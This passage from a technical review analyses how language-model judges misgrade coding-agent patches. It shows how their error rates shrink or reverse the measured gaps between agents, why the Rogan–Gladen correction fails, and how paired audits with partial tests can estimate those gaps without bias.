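The newer models in Farrag's study accepted hardly any of the buggy short programs, whereas the patch-only judges that Li tested had median false acceptance rates of 40% to 66% on repository patches. A likely reason is that mistakes are much easier to see in a short program, where the whole function is in view and the bug is usually in a line or two. In a repository, the mistake may be a missing change or a conflict with code in another file, and a judge that finds nothing wrong in the lines it can see will tend to accept the patch. Agents also often test their patches before submitting them, which removes many of the obvious mistakes.

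False rejections often come from overly strict criteria. Google's uncorrected rubrics led the judge to reject a third of the valid patches, and Jin and Chen saw a similar effect when they asked for a fix in their prompts. Farrag found that a judge can also look too strict when its rejection is right and the label is wrong.

Making a judge stricter mostly reduces the number of invalid patches it accepts but increases the number of valid ones it rejects. Giving it better information can reduce both errors. At Google, when a corrected rubric replaced the gold patch, invalid patches accepted fell from 29 to 22 and valid patches rejected fell from 7 to 3.

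### How human disagreement limits the score

If some of the labels are wrong, even a perfect judge will appear to make mistakes. Suppose a judge is right with probability $a$, a label is wrong with probability $e$, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. The judge will then match the labels with probability

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

The Google study gives an idea of how large $e$ can be. Three raters chose between two labels, so each of the 34 disputed patches had one rater in the minority, and about 10% of the individual labels differed from the majority. If a single rater had labelled every patch, and the majority was always right, a perfect judge would have scored about 90%, and a judge right 95% of the time would have scored 86%. Any two raters agreed on only about 80% of the patches.

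Using a consensus of several people reduces this noise but makes it harder to compare judges with people. At Google, the raters' average kappa with the consensus was 0.76, compared with 0.57 for the judge, but the raters had an advantage because they had helped set the consensus.

He and colleagues show that the comparison can also favour the judge. In one of their datasets, nine students rated the readability of Java code. The students' agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.23, while Mistral Large's agreement with their median rating was 0.28. A median is easier to match than one person's rating because it is less noisy. When He and colleagues compared each student with the median of the other eight, agreement was 0.40, higher than the model's.

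A judge can appear better than people on disputed items because those items were selected for disagreement among the people it is compared with. On code summaries where the human raters disagreed, GPT-4 Turbo appeared to be much better than people at judging whether the content was adequate. But when He and colleagues put one of the human raters in the judge's place and used the other two to pick out the disputed summaries, that rater had a similar lead.

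Judges seem to do better on narrow questions. For *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications, two people checked model responses against 852 specific criteria and agreed on 89.6% of them. On average, a single verdict from a language model agreed with one of the two people 89.9% of the time. Most of these criteria were clear enough for people to agree on, but a general question, such as whether a patch is valid, may not be.

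Researchers can also leave out the disputed items, but the score then covers only the easy cases. In the Google study, the judge was right on 88% of the patches on which the raters were unanimous. The published figures imply that it was right on only 19 of the other 34 (56%), whereas it would have been right on 25 if it had rejected them all. Someone using the judge on new patches would not know which ones people would dispute.

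## What judge errors do to comparisons between agents

Developers often want to know which of two agents is better, not whether a particular patch is right. A judge can misgrade many patches and still rank the agents correctly, as long as it errs equally often for both. If it is more lenient with one, it can exaggerate or reverse the gap between them.

### Equal error rates shrink the gap

Suppose a judge accepts 85% of the patches that pass the tests (its true acceptance rate) and 55% of those that fail (its false acceptance rate). The judge's *Youden index*, J, is the first rate minus the second, or 0.30. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts passing and failing patches equally often.

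Let $p$ be an agent's resolve rate, $t$ the judge's true acceptance rate and $f$ its false acceptance rate. The share of the agent's patches that the judge accepts is

$$q = tp + f(1-p) = f + Jp$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same for an old agent and a new one, $f$ cancels when we subtract one agent's $q$ from the other's:

$$q_{new} - q_{old} = J\,(p_{new} - p_{old})$$

Suppose a judge accepts 85% of passing patches and 55% of failing ones, whichever agent wrote them. The judged gap between two agents then has the right sign but is only J times the true size, where J is the difference between those two rates, here 0.30. If the old agent resolves 600 of 1,000 issues and the new one resolves 640, the judge accepts 730 patches from the old agent (510 passing and 220 failing) and 742 from the new one (544 passing and 198 failing). A true gain of 4 percentage points looks like a gain of 1.2 points,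 which is much harder to distinguish from chance.

Real patch-only judges shrink the gaps between agents by about this much. When Li compared successive versions of agents, the three judges had median Youden indices between 0.19 and 0.38.

### Unequal error rates can reverse it

Now suppose the judge is more lenient with the new agent and accepts 248 of its 360 failing patches (69%) instead of 198 (55%). It then accepts 792 of the new agent's patches, and the judged gain is 6.2 points. Of these, 1.2 points are the shrunken true gain and 5 points are *differential error*, written δ:

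$$q_{new} - q_{old} = J_{old}\,(p_{new} - p_{old}) + \delta$$

$$\delta = p_{new}(t_{new} - t_{old}) + (1 - p_{new})(f_{new} - f_{old})$$

In words, δ is the change in the new agent's judged score when the old agent's error rates give way to its own.

If the judge is harsher with the new agent instead and accepts only 148 of its failing patches, δ is −5 points. The judged gain is then 1.2 − 5 = −3.8 points, so the better agent looks worse. The ranking reverses when δ has the opposite sign to the true gap and is larger in magnitude than J times that gap. With a J of 0.30, just over 1.2 points of differential error reverses a 4-point gain. Judging more issues narrows the interval around the judged gain but does not correct this error.

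Li's experiment with customer-service conversations showed a reversal of this kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 9 points higher than GPT-4o on retail tasks under the benchmark's reward. GPT-6 Sol, as judge, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead, partly because it penalised Claude for breaking a procedural rule that does not affect the reward. The judge's overall J on these tasks was 0.11, which alone would shrink the 9-point gap to about 1 point, so the differential error must have been close to 19 points.

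A judge that agrees closely with the tests can still rank two agents in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if a judge agrees with the reference on a share $r$ of each agent's outputs, it is certain to rank two agents correctly only if their reference scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$. Ugare and Chandra's best judge matched the tests on 93% of patches, which would guarantee the order only for gaps above 14 percentage points. This is the worst case, in which every error favours one agent or counts against the other, but leading agents often differ by only a few points.

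### Judges are more lenient with stronger agents

In Li's data, when judges' error rates differ between agents, the difference usually favours the stronger agent. Simply comparing false acceptance rates would be misleading, because strong agents fail mostly on hard issues, where the judges accept more failing patches from all agents. Li therefore compared each agent's failing patches with other agents' failing patches for the same issue.

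Even then, false acceptance rose with the agent's resolve rate. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.82 over the three judges, where 1 would mean that both put the agents in the same order. False acceptance was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the 35 agents than for the weaker half. The correlation disappeared when Li shuffled the verdicts among agents with the same issue and the same test result, so the correlation does not arise merely because agents solve different issues.

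The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' passing patches, but this increase was smaller, so J tends to fall as agents improve (mean correlation −0.75). The OpenHands follow-up, on the same issues, showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.94 for false acceptance and −0.94 for J.

One possible reason is that strong agents make less obvious mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which studied how language models check each other's solutions, found that weak models' errors are easy to reject because these models often contradict themselves, while strong models' wrong solutions tend to be consistent. Similarly, a strong agent's failing patch may be a tidy change that misses one case. Weak agents' empty patches explain little of the link, since the correlation is still 0.78 without them.

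### Rankings and release decisions

The judges still ranked the 35 agents much as the tests did. Kendall's rank correlation between a judge's ranking and the tests' ranking was between 0.71 and 0.79, which means that, ignoring ties, the two put about 86% to 90% of pairs of agents in the same order.

When a judge and a test script rank two agents in different orders, the agents tend to be close in performance. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared a judge with a largely automatic check of task success for 25 customer-service agents. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94 (by a different measure from Kendall's). But when two agents' success rates were within 10 points of each other, the judge ranked the less successful one higher 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for wider gaps.

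A developer deciding whether to release a new version is usually comparing two versions that perform similarly. Li chose 20 pairs of successive public configurations before seeing any verdicts. For each pair, Li calculated 95% intervals for the new version's gain, one from the tests and one from each judge. An interval entirely above zero counted as an upgrade.

| | Judge finds an upgrade | Judge is inconclusive |
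|---|---|---|
| **Tests find an upgrade** | 24 | 3 |
| **Tests are inconclusive** | 8 | 25 |

The judge and the tests led to different decisions in 11 of the 60 comparisons. In eight of them, the judge's scores indicated an upgrade that the test results did not establish. For example, a new configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.4 points lower than the old one on the tests, with an interval for the difference of −5.2 to +4.4. It scored 8.0 points higher than the old one when GPT-5 mini was the judge and 9.6 points higher when GPT-6 Sol was, with both intervals above zero.

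Some of the eight upgrades may be real improvements, because the tests' best estimate of the change was positive for six of them. All three judges' scores showed a gain of 10 to 16 points from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5. The tests showed a gain of 4.0 points, with an interval that just includes zero. The new version may be better, as the judges' scores indicated, but the test results don't justify nearly as much confidence.

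In Li's simulations, a judge with the same overall accuracy as the real judges but no differential error disagreed with the tests' decision more often, in about 33% of comparisons against 18%. It shrank real gains so much that many upgrades looked inconclusive. The real judges' leniency towards stronger agents more than offset this shrinkage, so they overstated the gain by 2.8 points on average.

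This worked well because many of the new versions were clearly better and none was clearly worse. If a new version's failing patches had become more convincing but no more correct, the judge would wrongly rate it as an upgrade.

Tests often can't separate close agents either. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined the top 30 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The median gap between neighbours was one issue out of 500, and the test results did not separate any neighbouring pair. The top ten all solved the same 285 issues and all failed the same 51, so their results differed on only the other 164. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, required a lead of at least two points and an interval that excluded zero to separate two agents. Of the 45 pairs among the top ten, 39 did not meet this standard.

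When two agents score close together, the choice of grader can change which one ranks first. Huang reports that on a benchmark of web agents, experts' labels put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while a GPT-4o-mini judge put GPT-4o first. According to Li, those two agents were only 1.7 points apart by the experts' labels.

A ranking of agents can be wrong even when a second judge agrees with it. The six models in SWE-Cycle kept their order when Guan and colleagues changed the judge model, but both judges could have been too lenient with the same models.

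### Correcting with an earlier agent's error rates

If J shrinks the gap, an obvious remedy is to measure the judge's error rates and undo the shrinkage. Solving $q = f + Jp$ for $p$ gives

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - f}{J}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from research on screening tests for diseases. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for language-model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. It works if the error rates are right for the agent being graded. Rates that a developer measures using the old version's test results may not be right for the new version.

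In the invented example, the judge accepts 79.2% of the new agent's patches. Correcting this figure with the old agent's rates gives an estimated resolve rate of (0.792 − 0.55) / 0.30, or 80.7%, but the true rate is 64%. The estimated gain is therefore 20.7 points instead of 4. Dividing by 0.30 removes the shrinkage, but it also magnifies the differential error from 5 points to 16.7. The uncorrected gain of 6.2 points was off by only 2.2, because the shrinkage offset part of the differential error.

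When Li used the old version's error rates to correct resolve rates for the 20 pairs of versions, the comparison got worse in 59 of 60 cases, and the mean error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. In 35% of cases, the corrected resolve rate was below 0% or above 100%, so Li had to replace it with 0% or 100%.

Some of that increase comes from noise in the measured error rates, which the formula also divides by J. But the correction multiplied the mean error by only about 1.7 for simulated judges with no differential error, compared with 5.2 for real judges. The increase also varies by judge. For Claude Opus 5.5, which graded only part of the sample, the mean error rose from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

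The correction can also make a reversal worse. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's grades put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's.

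Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing a correction between them. This requires labelled outputs from both models, so sharing the correction saves no labelling the first time, though it could later if the rates turn out to be stable.

Correcting every agent's score with the same error rates can rank the agents wrongly even when those rates are measured exactly. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated four agents and corrected their judged scores with the exact average error rates from a calibration sample. The corrected scores put the four agents in the wrong order in all 250 runs, and the bias reached 24.5 points for one agent.

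Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict does not always correct its errors either. Ameur and colleagues point out that if a judge usually accepts a certain kind of bad patch, a majority of its votes will accept it even more often. Taking the majority verdict of different judges helps only if their errors cancel, and the errors of Li's three judges mostly did not. The majority's differential error was still detectable in 11 of the 20 version pairs.

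### When only some tasks have tests

A team with tests for only some of its tasks can do better with a *paired audit*. It draws a random sample of tasks, runs the tests on both agents' patches for them, and has the judge grade both agents' patches for every task. It then combines the results:

$$\hat{D} = D_{tests} + \lambda\,(D_{judge,\,all} - D_{judge,\,sample})$$

Each $D$ is the new agent's score minus the old one's. Suppose the tests show a gain of 4 points on the sample. The judge's scores show a gain of 8 points on the sample but only 6 on the full set of tasks, which suggests that the sample happened to favour the new agent. With a weight λ of 0.2, the estimate falls to 4 + 0.2 × (6 − 8) = 3.6 points.

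The two judged gains have the same expected value because the sample is random. If the weight is fixed, the judge cannot bias the estimate, even if it favors one agent. At worst it adds noise, which a small weight limits. This method is called prediction-powered inference, or PPI++ when the weight is tuned to the data.

The judge adds very little precision. In Li's simulated audits of 80 tasks, the tests alone gave a 95% interval with an average width of 14.9 points. Adding the judge with a tuned weight narrowed it to 14.2 points, about as much as testing seven more tasks would. With a weight of 1, the judge widened it to 19.8 points.

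Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the gap between them depends on the few tasks where their results differ. A judge helps only if it can identify those differences, but the median correlation between the differences measured by the judge and by the tests was only 0.21. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no better at the task than the model it evaluates can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half. In Li's comparisons, the average reduction was about 8%.

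An interval 14 points wide is still too wide to establish a gain of 4 points. Li calculates that if two versions get different results on 25% of tasks, a team needs tests for about 778 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain on future tasks. A judge with a correlation of 0.21 would reduce this to about 740. A team with 80 tests can detect a large improvement or a serious regression, but for a small change it will usually have to write more tests or accept the uncertainty.

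The judge is still useful for screening. If the gap between two agents' judge scores is far larger than the judge's usual errors, the ranking is probably right. If several candidates look similar, the judge can help decide which pair to test first. But Li advises against releasing a version based only on a difference in judge scores.

Tasks that already have tests are rarely a random sample of all tasks, since teams tend to write tests for code that is important or easy to test. A team that audits only those tasks learns little about the others, where both the agents and the judge may behave differently. To include the others, the team has to draw tasks at random and then write the missing tests or have engineers review the patches.

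Very small samples also give unreliable intervals. In Li's simulations with 20 tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true difference only 89.5% of the time. Li suggests 40 tasks as a rough minimum.

Adding tasks until the result looks decisive is also risky. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every task, it contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of simulated runs. A team should fix the sample size in advance or use a wider interval designed for repeated checks.

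### The tests' own errors

All of Li's results for coding agents measure the judges against tests, which also have a Youden index (J). In the earlier example of a benchmark with flawed tasks, the weak agent wrote 30 correct patches out of 100 and the strong one wrote 90, but the tests passed 33 and 79. Measured against the correct answers, the tests had a J of about 0.77, so they reduced a gap of 60 points to 46.

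Tests can have differential error too, for example when only one of two models remembers a detail that an overspecified test requires. This could explain the judges' apparent leniency if the tests wrongly failed more of the strong agents' patches and the judges were right to accept them. Li's blinded reviewer, GPT-5.5, found no sign of this, as it disputed such failures about equally often for strong and weak agents. Adjusting the error rates for its verdicts also hardly changed the correlation between false acceptance and resolve rate. Across the three judges, the correlation without matching by issue was 0.85 to 0.90 before the adjustment and 0.81 to 0.89 after it.

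Faulty tests are therefore probably not the main reason for the link, unless the reviewer misjudges convincing patches the way the judges do. Errors in the tests can still skew a paired audit, because it estimates the gap in test results. A team that distrusts its tests would need engineers to grade the sampled patches, preferably without knowing which agent wrote them.
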